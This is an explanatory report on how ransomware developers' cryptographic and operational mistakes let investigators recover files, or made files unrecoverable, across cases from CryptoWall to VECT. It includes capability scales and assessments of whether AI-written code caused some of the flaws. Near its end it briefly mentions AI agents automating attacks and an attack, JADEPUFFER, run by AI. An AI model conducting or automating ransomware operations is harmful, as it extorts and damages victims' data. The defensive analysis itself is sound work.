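# What attackers' mistakes reveal about their capability, and how AI might remove them

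## Attackers, their mistakes and levels of capability

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment for the key. In 2026 attackers used a ransomware variant against two South Korean companies and demanded 770 million won in total. Both were small or medium-sized firms, one making health foods and the other car parts, according to 박 (2026), in *랜섬웨어, 즉시 신고시 일사천리 지원”…정부, 랜섬웨어 복구 돕는다*. Neither company paid. *하마터면 7억7000만원 날릴 뻔"....랜섬웨어 피해 복구에 가슴 쓸어 내린 사연* (최, 2026) reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and the police found a flaw in the malware's encryption and built a tool that recovered all the data. The attackers had got past both firms' defences and encrypted their files, but they lost the ransom because of the flaw in their own software.

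An attacker mistake is an error in an attacker's code, cryptography or conduct that works against the attacker's own aim. Destroying files beyond repair is therefore a mistake for an extortionist but not for a saboteur. Clumsy code that does its job is not a mistake, and neither is an attack that fails because the victim kept good backups. A mistake helps no one until somebody notices it. KISA credits much of the result to the two Korean firms' quick reporting of the attack, though it has an interest in encouraging such reports.

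### How ransomware holds files hostage

Ransomware commonly uses two layers of encryption. The malware generates a file key, a long random number that is used both to scramble a file's contents and to unscramble them. Many ciphers also take a nonce, a number used only once so that the same key gives different output each time. The nonce need not be secret, but recovering the file requires both the nonce and the key.

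The other layer keeps the file key out of the victim's reach. The operator has two mathematically linked keys. The public key can only encrypt, and the private key decrypts what the public key has encrypted. The malware carries the public key and encrypts the file key with it, so the victim's disk holds an encrypted file and an encrypted key. Hive, a ransomware family, left its encrypted keys in a particular place on the disk, and KISA's recovery tool used them to identify the version of Hive, according to Lim in *KISA Distributes the World's First 'Hive Ransomware Integrated Recovery Tool'*.

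If the victim pays, the operator decrypts the file key with the private key and supplies a decryptor, a program that restores the files. The mathematics is ordinary (secure websites and email rely on the same idea), and when the programmer implements it correctly, the victim cannot decrypt the files without the operator's help. But decryption depends on a few short pieces of data. If a defender can guess or find the file key, the victim can recover the files without paying. If the file key or the nonce is lost, the files stay locked permanently, because even the operator cannot decrypt them with the private key alone.

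### Control servers and rented malware

Many intrusions also need a connection to a control server, the computer from which an attacker directs malware and collects what it steals. For example, according to the security company Arete, the ransomware group Anubis used a hidden remote-access program that sent its control server the infected computer's name, the user's name, the network domain and the operating system version. These details let an attacker identify the infected computer and decide what to do with it. The server is also a target, because its software may have faults and somebody has to rent it, log in to it and keep it online.

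Ransomware developers often leave the break-ins to others. In ransomware-as-a-service, they maintain the malware and rent it to affiliates, who carry out the intrusions and give the developers a share of the ransom. *전문화된 랜섬웨어 조직…공격 대상 전방위 확대* (박, 2026) describes gangs with separate roles for writing the malware, breaking in, spreading it and negotiating. Developers typically give affiliates a web panel for managing victims and keys. *Scammers pose as ransomware recovery agents* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that a group called Ransom Busters claimed to have hacked such panels and offered victims their decryption keys for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers thought the sellers were probably the affiliates themselves.

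This division of labour makes skill harder to judge, because the developer usually causes flaws in the encryption, while the affiliate usually makes the mistakes inside the victim's network. An affiliate may be more or less skilled than the developer whose software they rent.

### Who pays for a mistake

Many of the best-known mistakes help the victim. The Korean flaw did, and a weakness in the ransomware program HScript seems to have done the same. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры требуют деньги, F6 возвращает файлы бесплатно* that the Russian company F6 learned to decrypt files locked by HScript less than a month after the program appeared. VolkLocker's developers left its master key on victims' machines, and the WannaCry worm of 2017 largely stopped spreading once a researcher registered a web address that its code looked up.

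Attackers make errors like this outside ransomware too. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nearly three dozen requests to move the bank's money. Four requests, worth about $81 million, went through. The fifth, for $20 million, misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in the name of a Sri Lankan non-profit. Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh for clarification, and the central bank stopped the transfer. According to Fortune (2016), the large number of requests had also raised alarm.

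Other errors hurt both the victim and the attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Деньги на бочку, а в бочке пусто*, warned of defective ransomware that may not return the files even after the victim has paid. When such an error makes the files unrecoverable by anyone, the program is an accidental wiper. Its operator may still collect ransoms from the first few victims, who have no way of knowing this. The error hurts the operator later, once word spreads that paying does not recover the files.

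Other mistakes expose the attacker without affecting the files. These are lapses in operational security, the habits attackers use to hide their identity, tools and plans. They help investigators with attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state is behind an attack. The exposure is often slight. For example, a computer's name in a log may link one intrusion to another but still leave investigators far from identifying a suspect.

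An attacker's mistake can spare the victim one harm but not another. Akira is one of the most prolific ransomware operations, with proceeds of about $244 million by late September 2025, according to a US government advisory published by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In August 2026 an Akira affiliate got into a company's network, copied its files out and then disabled the security software on a machine before launching the encryptor. Disabling it that way apparently left the machine with too little memory to run the encryptor, so the encryption failed. *Akira Hits Safe Mode* (2026), by Huntress, the firm whose security software was disabled, calls this a lucky side effect, "not a defence you can plan around", and points out that the files had already been stolen. The affiliate could still threaten to publish them. Stealing files as well as encrypting them, so that attackers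 can make this second threat, is known as double extortion.

### Why attackers err

It is often unclear why an attacker made a mistake, even though its effect is usually obvious. Some attackers don't know any better, such as someone with no training in cryptography who invents a cipher. Others know what to do but slip. Some knowingly take a shortcut because they think the careful way isn't worth the time, and they sometimes suffer the consequences.

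A slip and a mistake made from ignorance can look identical from outside. "Fandation" might come from someone who could not spell "foundation", or from a tired typist who could. Either way, the person belonged to a team that had broken into a central bank and sent out dozens of payment orders in its name, so one misspelling is weak evidence that the team lacked skill. The Akira crash is also hard to classify. The affiliate moved fast and followed a routine that Huntress knew well from earlier cases, but the step that went wrong was one Huntress had never seen from Akira. The affiliate looks like a practised intruder who was ignorant of one technical point, rather than a novice.

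Capable attackers sometimes choose simple methods on purpose, and of the causes of crude work, this one most easily misleads an observer. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 Defense Science Board study for the US Department of Defense, observes that the strongest attackers use the lowest level of technique that will achieve their objective. This hides them among the mass of ordinary attacks and keeps their best methods secret. Crude work may therefore come from an unskilled attacker or from a state service that saw no need for anything better, and in the second case it is a mistake only if it backfires.

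### Two published scales of capability

A capability level is a rating of what an attacker can do, from a lone novice to a well-funded state service. The Defense Science Board's scale has six tiers, grouped in pairs by what the attacker can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that let an intruder in.

Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit known vulnerabilities. Tier I attackers run malicious code that other people wrote, while those in Tier II can write some of their own. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new vulnerabilities. These two tiers differ mainly in size, as Tier IV consists of large, organised criminal or state teams. Tiers V and VI consist of a few states that can create vulnerabilities in well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with a product during manufacture or delivery. The Board wrote that attackers at this level invest billions of dollars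 and years of work. A Tier VI state also uses spies and physical access, and has the people and money to run many such operations at once.

The ranking depends on the novelty of an attacker's methods and on the money, staff and time behind them. The Board put Flame, a recently discovered piece of malware, in Tier IV because software so complex most likely needed a well-funded professional team. It based this inference on the program's most impressive feature and made no use of its faults. The Board also identified two ways that tools can give a misleading picture of the people using them. Low-tier attackers can pick up sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed, and states sometimes work through non-state groups, which then gain access to capabilities above their own tier.

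RAND, an American research organisation, published another scale in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect the trained parameters of AI systems from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how. Each level describes an operation of roughly the following size.

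| Level | RAND's title | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
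| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades |

Insiders don't fit this grid well. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale to allow rough comparison, and it describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum.

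RAND rates the operation, whereas the Board mostly rates the attacker. Under RAND's system, a capable group that makes an untargeted or low-priority attack counts as OC2 for that attack, and an experienced hacker who attacks random targets counts as OC1. The same people can therefore be rated at different levels from one attack to the next. This convention is more useful for inferring skill from mistakes, because it allows for good attackers who are not trying very hard.

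Neither scale is based on error rates. RAND comes closer, because it asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. A tendency to make mistakes would lower a score, but so would a target without the necessary weakness or an attacker unwilling to take the risk. Each score also represents the most capable actor within its level. The scores therefore cannot show how often a typical member of a crime syndicate makes mistakes. Better-funded attackers may err less because they can afford testing and review, but they also write more code and employ more people, which gives them more chances to err. The definitions of the levels do not establish which effect is larger.

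### Skill and the margin from mistakes

A broken cipher or a careless login may still be some evidence that an attacker belongs low on a scale like these. That evidence is weaker because experts also make mistakes, capable attackers may deliberately save effort, and the flaw may be in a rented tool that someone else wrote.

If attackers rarely made mistakes, defenders would lose the margin from mistakes, which is the harm they now avoid because attackers err. For the two Korean companies, this margin includes at most 770 million won in ransom, since they might have bargained or refused, plus whatever a longer stoppage would have cost them. The margin for all victims is much harder to estimate, and these two companies are few compared with the number attacked. KISA received 145 reports of ransomware from companies in the first half of 2026, against 82 a year earlier. Over the same six months,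 ransomware gangs named 5,984 victims worldwide on the sites where they publish stolen data, up 35.1%, according to figures from the security firm S2W reported in *韓 기업 노리는 랜섬웨어 조직 1년 새 두 배 늘어* (곽, 2026).

The Defense Science Board's study describes a case in which the attackers left defenders very few clues. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen typewriters modified by Soviet agents reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. American intelligence learned of them through a tip from a friendly service. Even then, a team of about 25 engineers using X-rays and working six days a week had to search for months.

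Few criminals have worked to that standard. Language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, could bring some of them closer to it by catching errors that a hurried or half-trained author would miss. The models could also supply faulty code to people who cannot check it. 최 reports a growing prospect that AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, will also automate the attack, in which case the model will make some of the mistakes.

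## Encryption errors that gave victims their files back

Most ransomware uses ciphers that nobody knows how to break. Rhysida, a family whose victims include hospitals and universities, encrypts files with a cipher called AES and encrypts the file keys with another called RSA. Its AES keys have 2^256 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for anyone to try them all. Some victims got their files back anyway, because Rhysida's programmers had mishandled the keys. Most other published recoveries were also possible because of mishandled keys. The ransomware made keys that were easy to guess, left a key where the victim could find it, or used the same key too many times.

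These cases are exceptions. In *From thanos to prometheus*, Gdanski and Kessem describe a recovery by IBM's X-Force security team, but they add that most organised criminal groups configure their encryption properly, which makes it almost always impossible to break. Cohen and Herzog, of the Israeli security company Check Point, write in *DarkBit Decoded* (2023) that the crudest failures had nearly died out by that year. They recall attackers of the previous decade who claimed in their ransom notes to use military-grade algorithms, when their code only combined every file with the same fixed byte.

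### A key on the victim's own disk

In early 2014, some victims of a program from the ransomware family known as CryptoDefense and CryptoWall had the key to their files without knowing it. The program generated its public and private keys on the infected computer, and its developers forgot to delete the private one, as Kotov and Rajpal (2023) explain in *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware*, a study they wrote in 2014 for the security company Bromium. They cite a Symantec report from March 2014 whose title puts the program's takings at over $34,000 in one month, so some victims probably paid for a key they already had.

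Kotov and Rajpal analyzed nearly 30 samples from six families that appeared in 2013 and 2014, when this kind of ransomware was new. They describe encryption errors in three of the six. Besides CryptoWall, these were DirtyDecrypt, whose encryption Check Point broke completely, and TorrentLocker, which used a home-made cipher with a single key. Most of the samples came from just two families, so the study doesn't reliably show how common such errors were, but it does show that developers were making them early on. The developers usually fixed a flaw in the next version, and Kotov and Rajpal concluded that malware authors read security reports.

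Eleven years later, a very similar error turned up in VolkLocker, a ransomware-for-hire program that the pro-Russian hacktivist group CyberVolk launched in August 2025. A version that attacks one operating system cost $800 to $1,100. The security company SentinelOne published the flaw that December in *CyberVolk Returns*.

VolkLocker uses one master key for every file on a machine, and its developers embedded that key in the program itself. Coveware (2025), a company that helps ransomware victims, describes using a new key for each file as the normal design. VolkLocker also writes the master key, unencrypted, to a hidden file and never deletes it. Each encrypted file begins with its own nonce, so a victim who finds the hidden file has both values needed for decryption. SentinelOne showed that the contents of the hidden file are enough to start a decryption.

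SentinelOne thinks the developers accidentally left the hidden file in after testing, and that they may not realise their affiliates are using versions that contain it. The embedded master key is harder to explain as an accident because the whole encryption scheme depends on it, so it looks more like ignorance or a shortcut.

SentinelOne does not say how many victims recovered their files, and victims had little time to do so. By default, VolkLocker deletes the user's documents, desktop, downloads and pictures folders after 48 hours. It also deletes them after three wrong keys are entered. A victim who did not hear of the flaw within two days could have lost those folders even though the key was still on the disk.

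### Keys that investigators could guess

Computers usually generate random keys with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that starts from a number called the seed and calculates a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who works out the seed can reproduce every key, however long the keys are.

In February 2024, researchers from Kookmin University in Seoul and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) reported an error of this kind in the Rhysida ransomware (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024, *A Method for Decrypting Data Infected with Rhysida Ransomware*). The programmers had chosen a random number generator designed for cryptography, but its output depended on when the ransomware started running. The clock value has 32 bits, so the generator could produce at most 2^32 different sequences, about 4.3 billion, which in effect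 made Rhysida's 256-bit keys no stronger than 32-bit ones.

The search can be much smaller than 4.3 billion values, because Windows records when each file last changed, and the ransomware must have started shortly before it changed the first one. This kind of clock counts seconds, so searching a whole day means trying only 86,400 values.

At least three other parties had already found the flaw in Rhysida and kept quiet about it when Kim and colleagues reported what they believed was its first successful decryption. Fabian Wosar, chief technology officer of the security company Emsisoft, listed them in a statement quoted in Risky Biz News' *Rhysida ransomware secretly decrypted nine months ago* (2024). Wosar found the flaw in May 2023, the month of the first known Rhysida attacks, and France's computer emergency team circulated a private paper about it in June. The third was Avast, an antivirus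 company owned by Gen Digital. Wosar dates its discovery to October, but Avast's researchers wrote in Gen Digital's *Decrypted* that they had been secretly giving victims a decryptor since August.

They kept the secret so that the gang would not learn of its error. A decryption specialist in Route Fifty's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) describes gangs that download a published decryptor, take it apart and fix their software within 24 hours. Wosar was frustrated by the Korean paper because, he told SC Media, it made the flaw trivial to fix. But the Korean researchers also made a free tool available to every victim, including those who had never heard of the private help. Avast publicly released its own decryptor after the flaw became public.

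Wosar also told SC Media that the Emsisoft team had restored hundreds of systems and had probably prevented about $100 million in ransom payments. This is by far the largest benefit anyone claims for the flaws described here, but it is one person's estimate. A system may be a single computer, so hundreds of them could belong to far fewer organisations, and the dollar figure depends on a guess about what those organisations would have paid. The private help did not stop the attacks. Risky Biz News counted more than 80 victims over the same nine months, and in November 2026 the threat researcher BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, still placed Rhysida in the top tier of gangs.

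A key can also be easy to break because it is too short. The developers of the ransomware Zeppelin used 512-bit RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. At 512 bits, a well-equipped team can do this. The security firm Unit 221B gave victims a disk that extracted the public key from an infected machine. The firm then broke the key on 800 processors that the hosting company Digital Ocean had donated. According to Reed (2023), the firm rescued an IT manager's organisation and more than 20 other victims this way.

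### From a flaw to a working decryptor

Before researchers can restore files encrypted with guessable keys, they have to work out how the program makes those keys, usually without its source code. Kim and colleagues did this for Rhysida by running 11 samples in a debugger, a tool that lets an analyst follow a program step by step.

To find the right seed, they generated the keys that Rhysida would have made from each candidate and tried them on the files the ransomware had encrypted first. A wrong key produces gibberish, so they could recognise the right one by checking for the standard opening bytes that many types of file have. Every PDF, for example, starts with "%PDF".

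The seed gave Kim and colleagues a list of keys, but they still had to work out which key belonged to which file. Rhysida draws 80 bytes from its generator for each file and uses the first 48 as the key and a nonce-like starting value. It encrypts several files at once, one on each processor, and gives each processor its own generator, so the researchers couldn't simply count along a single sequence. They recovered the order from the way the program lists files and the times at which the files changed, which Windows records in millionths of a second. Where a few files shared a time, they tried every key in the group on every file. Such groups are small; the researchers calculated that even on a very fast processor, four files could share a time only if they totalled 22 bytes or less.

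Their evidence that the method works is thinner than their analysis. They show a picture of decrypted files but do not say how many files or machines they tested, or what share of the files they recovered. Avast's tool partly makes up for this because it exploited the same program independently and, according to Gen Digital, restored files for numerous organisations. Gen Digital is also more open about the limits. The decryptor must run on the machine where the files were encrypted, because the drive letters, the order of the files and the number of processor cores all affect the result. Very short text files may be unrecoverable, and unusual file formats need extra work. The search for the seed usually takes a few seconds.

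A decryptor has to be fast to be useful to a large organisation. Gdanski and Kessem's team at IBM built one for Prometheus, ransomware from 2021 that generated its encryption keys from a seed, the number of milliseconds since the computer last started. The team could usually estimate this number to within 6,000, and decrypting a file took about 10 seconds, or about three hours for 1,000 files. Gdanski and Kessem warn that some open-source tools can take five hours or more per file, which would be about seven months for the same 1,000. IBM's decryptor worked only on files with recognisable opening bytes, but these included most office documents and pictures. It helped a client recover without a key from the attackers.

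The Akira gang, whose encryptor crashed in the case described earlier, has also made errors in handling keys. It released breakable encryption at least twice, despite proceeds in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Avast built a decryptor for a version from before mid-2023. *Decrypting Encrypted files from Akira Ransomware* (2025) describes recovering one company's data from a different version, which attacks Linux servers, by using a set of graphics processors to search for the keys. A version released since then resists this method.

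A recovery firm's private claim to have cracked ransomware deserves less trust than a published method. *Fake Decryption Tools Masked $11M Markup in Ransomware Recovery Scheme* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a man was charged with defrauding clients of MonsterCloud, a recovery firm. He allegedly paid ransomware groups for the decryption keys and billed the clients far more.

### One key for many files

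A stream cipher uses the key to generate a long string of random-looking bits. It combines this string with the file using XOR (⊕), which gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. If P is the original file and K is the string, the encrypted file is C = P ⊕ K. XORing C with K cancels K out and restores P.

This is secure only if each string encrypts just one file. Suppose a program uses K for two files, so that C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, and the victim still has a clean copy of the first file, perhaps as an email attachment. The victim can then compute K as P₁ ⊕ C₁ and recover the second file as C₂ ⊕ K, without guessing a key or breaking a cipher.

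TorrentLocker used a home-made stream cipher, which was broken in 2014 because it used one key. Seven years later, a Korean team found a reuse error in Ragnar Locker, a much more modern program. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that work, a victim who had the originals of certain data could use them to decrypt everything else.

Unlike most of the other programmers in these cases, Hive's developers replaced a tested cipher with their own method, which combined each file with two random numbers by XOR. Researchers, several of whom later studied Rhysida, realised that the encrypted data gave them equations they could solve for the key. According to Risky Biz News, the team released a paper and a free decryptor in June 2022.

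### Changes to borrowed code

Criminals can copy an encryption scheme instead of designing one. The developers of Babuk, a ransomware program that appeared in early 2021, shut down in the middle of that year and leaked their full source code, which many other groups have since built on. Red Hot Cyber's *Midnight Ransomware* (2025) reported in November that Gen Digital had released a free decryptor, under its Norton brand, for Midnight, one of the programs based on Babuk.

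Midnight's developers kept most of Babuk's structure but changed the cryptography, according to Vojtáš in *Decrypted*, Gen Digital's analysis of the ransomware. Babuk encrypted files with the HC-256 cipher and protected the keys with elliptic-curve cryptography, while Midnight uses ChaCha20 and RSA. Both are respectable choices, and Vojtáš thinks the developers probably meant to improve the ransomware, but their changes introduced the weakness. Hackread's *Norton Crack Midnight Ransomware, Release Free Decryptor* traces the error to Midnight's use of the RSA key and adds that it allowed partial decryption, which the researchers developed into a practical tool.

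Gen Digital has published less about this flaw than the Korean team did about Rhysida's. Vojtáš writes that decryption is possible "under certain conditions" but does not say what they are, how often the tool works, or how many victims it has helped. The tool is also available through *How to use the Midnight ransomware decryptor* on No More Ransom, a website where police forces and security companies offer free decryptors.

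Midnight's developers could evidently modify a complex program and keep it running, but they apparently could not tell that their version was weaker than the original. Testing would not necessarily have alerted them, because a program with this kind of flaw still encrypts files and still restores them for a victim who pays. Gdanski and Kessem blame errors of this sort on developers who assemble patchwork code and dabble in cryptography without expertise.

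CyberVolk's history fits this explanation. The group's earlier ransomware also descended from Babuk, by way of another group's program, and it encrypted its file keys with RSA, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware* database. VolkLocker, the later program, carries its master key unprotected. The group may have changed programmers in between, or the earlier program's competent encryption may have come from Babuk.

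### A weak generator in a state-linked tool

In February 2023 an attack shut down the computer systems of the Technion, an Israeli university. A new group calling itself DarkBit claimed responsibility and demanded 80 bitcoin, then worth about $1.7 million. Israel's National Cyber Directorate attributed the attack to MuddyWater, a group with links to the Iranian government. Microsoft also tied MuddyWater to the attack, and said a second group had broken in and then worked with MuddyWater to deploy the ransomware.

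Cohen and Herzog examined the Windows version of DarkBit's ransomware. They first checked whether it was really ransomware, since a state that wants to destroy data can disguise the destruction as botched extortion. They ran it on many files, substituting their own key pair, and it encrypted and decrypted them correctly. This slightly surprised them, because they presumed the attackers never meant to give any data back. They could not obtain a sample of a second version, made for VMware ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one server.

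The Israeli security company Profero did encounter that version in 2023, when it responded to a DarkBit attack on several ESXi servers. The ransomware had the same general fault as Rhysida. Profero found that it produced predictable keys, which cut the number of possible keys to a few billion (report quoted in Paganini, 2025, *Researchers cracked the encryption used by DarkBit ransomware*).

Searching through billions of keys is feasible but slow. Profero needed a day on high-performance computers to find the key to the first virtual disk, a large file that holds the entire contents of a virtual computer. Repeating this for every disk would have been too slow and expensive, so the team looked for a better method.

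DarkBit's ransomware, like Rhysida and Midnight, encrypts only parts of a large file, which saves time and normally still makes the file unusable. But virtual disks are mostly empty, so much of what it encrypted was empty space. Profero's team could therefore copy most of the files it needed from the damaged disks without decrypting anything.

Profero announced the work in August 2025, about two years after the attack. It has not released its tool but offered to help other DarkBit victims on request, according to ThaiCERT's *DarkBit Ransomware Decrypted, Allowing Victims to Recover Data Without Paying Ransom*. The attackers in Profero's case had also asked for 80 bitcoin, but they would not negotiate and seemed to want disruption and embarrassment more than money. Their errors therefore let the victim recover files that it probably could not have recovered by paying.

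## Encryption errors that destroyed files for good

Mistakes with keys and nonces can also turn ransomware into an accidental wiper. The best documented example is VECT 2.0, a rented ransomware program with versions for Windows, Linux and VMware ESXi. The group behind it began recruiting in December 2025 and released version 2.0 two months later. In late April, Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) showed that all three versions permanently damage any file larger than 131,072 bytes (128 KB), which includes many ordinary office documents.

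### How VECT 2.0 loses its nonces

Like Midnight, VECT encrypts files with ChaCha20, using a 32-byte key and 12-byte nonces. For a file of up to 128 KB, VECT generates one nonce, encrypts the whole file and adds the nonce to the end, so the operators can restore the file.

In larger files, VECT encrypts only four blocks of up to 32 KB each, one at the start of each quarter of the file. It generates a new random nonce for each block but stores each nonce in the same place in memory, overwriting the one before. It then writes only the fourth nonce to the file. The other three are not saved anywhere, including on the operators' servers.

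Investigators can't guess the missing nonces as they guessed Rhysida's keys, so the loss is permanent. The developers' one sound choice about randomness was to get VECT's nonces from the operating system's secure random number generator, and a 12-byte nonce has 2^96 possible values, roughly an 8 followed by 28 zeros.

The damaged part of a large file can be quite small. Check Point Research and RansomLook's *VECT 2.0 Ransomware*, an analysis of one Windows sample, both describe the malware as encrypting four blocks and leaving the rest of the file unencrypted. The three blocks that can't be recovered total 96 KB, which is three quarters of a file just over the threshold for large files, about 9% of a 1 MB file, and less than a ten-thousandth of a 1 GB virtual disk. Check Point writes at one point that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable, and RansomLook also puts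 the loss at about 75%, but that figure fits only files just over the threshold.

Losing 96 KB can still ruin a file. One of the lost blocks is always at the beginning, where many formats keep the information that programs need to open the file. Specialists may be able to salvage some of the rest, as Profero did with DarkBit's virtual disks. The ESXi version skips blocks that contain only zeros, so a mostly empty disk may lose less. The security company Morphisec offers to recover some of the files that VECT damages, but its own analysis, *VECT* (Edri, 2026), gives no success rate and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

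Edri also found that smaller files are less safe than Check Point Research had thought. The Windows version tries to read files of up to 128 KB into a 32 KB space in memory. A file between those sizes may end up renamed but not encrypted, or partly altered. The program also works on many files at once using shared memory, so data from one file can overwrite data from another. VECT adds ".vect" to a file's name before encrypting its contents, so a renamed file may still have its original contents.

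Victims may not need to pay for the small files that VECT does encrypt properly. The sample RansomLook examined uses a single built-in key to encrypt every file on every machine, much like VolkLocker's master key. Anyone who has a copy of that build can extract the key and decrypt the small files. RansomLook did not check whether other builds contain the same key.

### VECT's other faults and the origin of its code

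Check Point Research got its samples through an account on BreachForums, a cybercrime forum that had agreed with VECT to make every member an affiliate. The affiliate panel looked professional, but much of what it offered did not work. Affiliates using the Linux and ESXi versions can choose between fast, medium and secure encryption, but the program ignores their choice. The Windows version contains code for detecting 44 analysis tools but never runs it. In the Linux version, the developers accidentally scrambled the program's text twice, which made it readable again.

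On a computer with eight processors, the Windows version of VECT starts 48 parallel tasks, so many that they slow the encryption. VECT's advertisement named the wrong variety of cipher, and several security reports repeated the error. In a shorter post for a general audience, Check Point argues that basic testing would have caught faults like these and that VECT is probably the work of newcomers.

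The Linux and ESXi versions also have an outdated list of countries where they avoid encrypting computers. Before encrypting, they check the computer's language and time zone, and they stop if these indicate a member of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. VECT's list includes Ukraine, which most ransomware services removed from theirs around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Many have since dropped the check altogether.

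Check Point Research has two theories about the outdated list. Either a language model wrote the code after learning from material that counted Ukraine as a member, or VECT's developers reused an old code base. Both would produce an outdated list, so the list isn't evidence for one over the other. The shorter post leans towards leaked code from before 2022 and says only that AI assistance "cannot be ruled out". VECT claims to have written everything from scratch. Edri compared the program with related builds, one of which was named DEVMAN 3.0. This suggests that the code has circulated under more than one brand, but it doesn't show who or what wrote it.

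Neither theory is proved, and both are about the country list rather than the lost nonces. A person or a model could have made the nonce error, in new code or old. Press coverage left out some of this uncertainty. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* mentions both theories, but according to the article's opening paragraph, Check Point thinks the code "was likely vibe coded using AI". Vibe coding means letting a model write a program from plain-language instructions, often with little checking.

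### Sicarii and Nitrogen

Sicarii, a ransomware service that also appeared in December 2025, destroys the kind of key that CryptoDefense left behind. Each time it runs, it generates a new pair of RSA keys on the victim's machine, uses them for the encryption and discards the private key, and the operators have no master key to replace it. The security company Halcyon reported the fault in January 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* describes Halcyon's findings.

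Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI tools, which it thinks could have contributed to the error. This claim is weak because Halcyon is only moderately confident in a possibility, and Computer Weekly's article cites nothing in the code to support it. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) does report that a Sicarii operator said in private messages that AI tools had helped build the group's leak site, where it names victims. That shows the group was willing to use AI, but not that a model wrote the malware's key-handling code.

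It is also less clear than with VECT that this was a mistake. Sicarii installs a script that corrupts the computer's startup files and wipes its disks the next time it starts. The group presents itself as Israeli, but Check Point Research suspects this identity may be false. If the operators wanted destruction, they lost nothing by discarding the key. But the operator in the private messages talked like an extortionist, claiming that the group had attacked three to six victims in about a month and that all had paid. In one case, the operator said, the group had lowered its price to about $10,000. If the claim is true and those victims had the faulty version, they paid for a decryptor that could not work. The group had publicly listed only one victim, a Greek manufacturer, and the operator called that attack "just a test".

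Nitrogen's error looks more like an ordinary programming mistake. Its developers based the program on leaked code from Conti, an older ransomware operation. According to Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026), the ESXi version loads the operators' public key into memory, then overwrites four bytes of it with zeros when storing another value. The program encrypts files with this damaged key, which has no known matching private key, so the operators' real private key cannot decrypt them. Coveware blames the developer and does not mention AI, whereas JADEPUFFER, another attack that lost its key, was run by AI.

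### Ryuk's faulty decryptor

Ransomware gangs were damaging paying victims' files well before they had AI coding tools. The Next Web's *Bitcoin-hungry hackers broke their own decryption tool, analysts warn* reported in December 2019 that Ryuk's operators had broken their own decryptor with an update. Ryuk was an established operation that had by then brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Emsisoft's *Caution! Ryuk Ransomware decryptor damages larger files, even if you pay*.

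Ryuk encrypted only parts of files larger than 57 million bytes. At the end of each file, it added a record that included the number of blocks it had encrypted. An update changed how Ryuk calculated the length of this record, so the decryptor cut off one byte too many when it removed the record.

In many files the last byte is only padding, and losing it does no harm. But many virtual disks and database files, including Oracle's, store important information there and would not load without it. Ryuk's decryptor usually made matters worse by deleting the encrypted copy after appearing to restore a file. Emsisoft offered a working replacement, but it could help only victims who still had copies of the encrypted files, and they still had to buy the key from the gang.

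This fault was milder than VECT's or Nitrogen's because the keys survived and a victim who had made copies could recover everything. But it shows that a rich and experienced gang could ship software that damaged its victims' data, so such an error need not come from inexperience or AI.

### What a broken decryptor does to the decision to pay

A victim of double extortion may pay for a decryptor, a promise that the attackers won't publish the stolen files, or both. The decryptor is worth about as much as the recovered files would be, multiplied by the probability that it works. With VECT, that probability is close to zero for large files, even if the operators are honest. In a statement to The Hacker News (2026), Eli Smadja of Check Point Research said "paying is not a recovery strategy" for VECT's victims. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser gave the same advice about Sicarii.

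Check Point and Halcyon both sell protection against ransomware, so they have an interest in telling companies to prepare rather than pay a ransom. This hardly matters for VECT, because several teams found the same flaw independently. The advice about Sicarii depends mostly on Halcyon's analysis, and Halcyon acknowledges that the developers might correct the fault.

Victims often can't tell that p is low. In its ransom note, VECT offers to decrypt up to four "small files" as proof that its tool works. VECT can restore only small files, so a successful demonstration wouldn't show that it can restore the victim's databases or backups. Coveware points out that Nitrogen's operators would fail a test on files from an ESXi server. It urges victims without usable backups to have the encrypted files analysed together with the malware that encrypted them.

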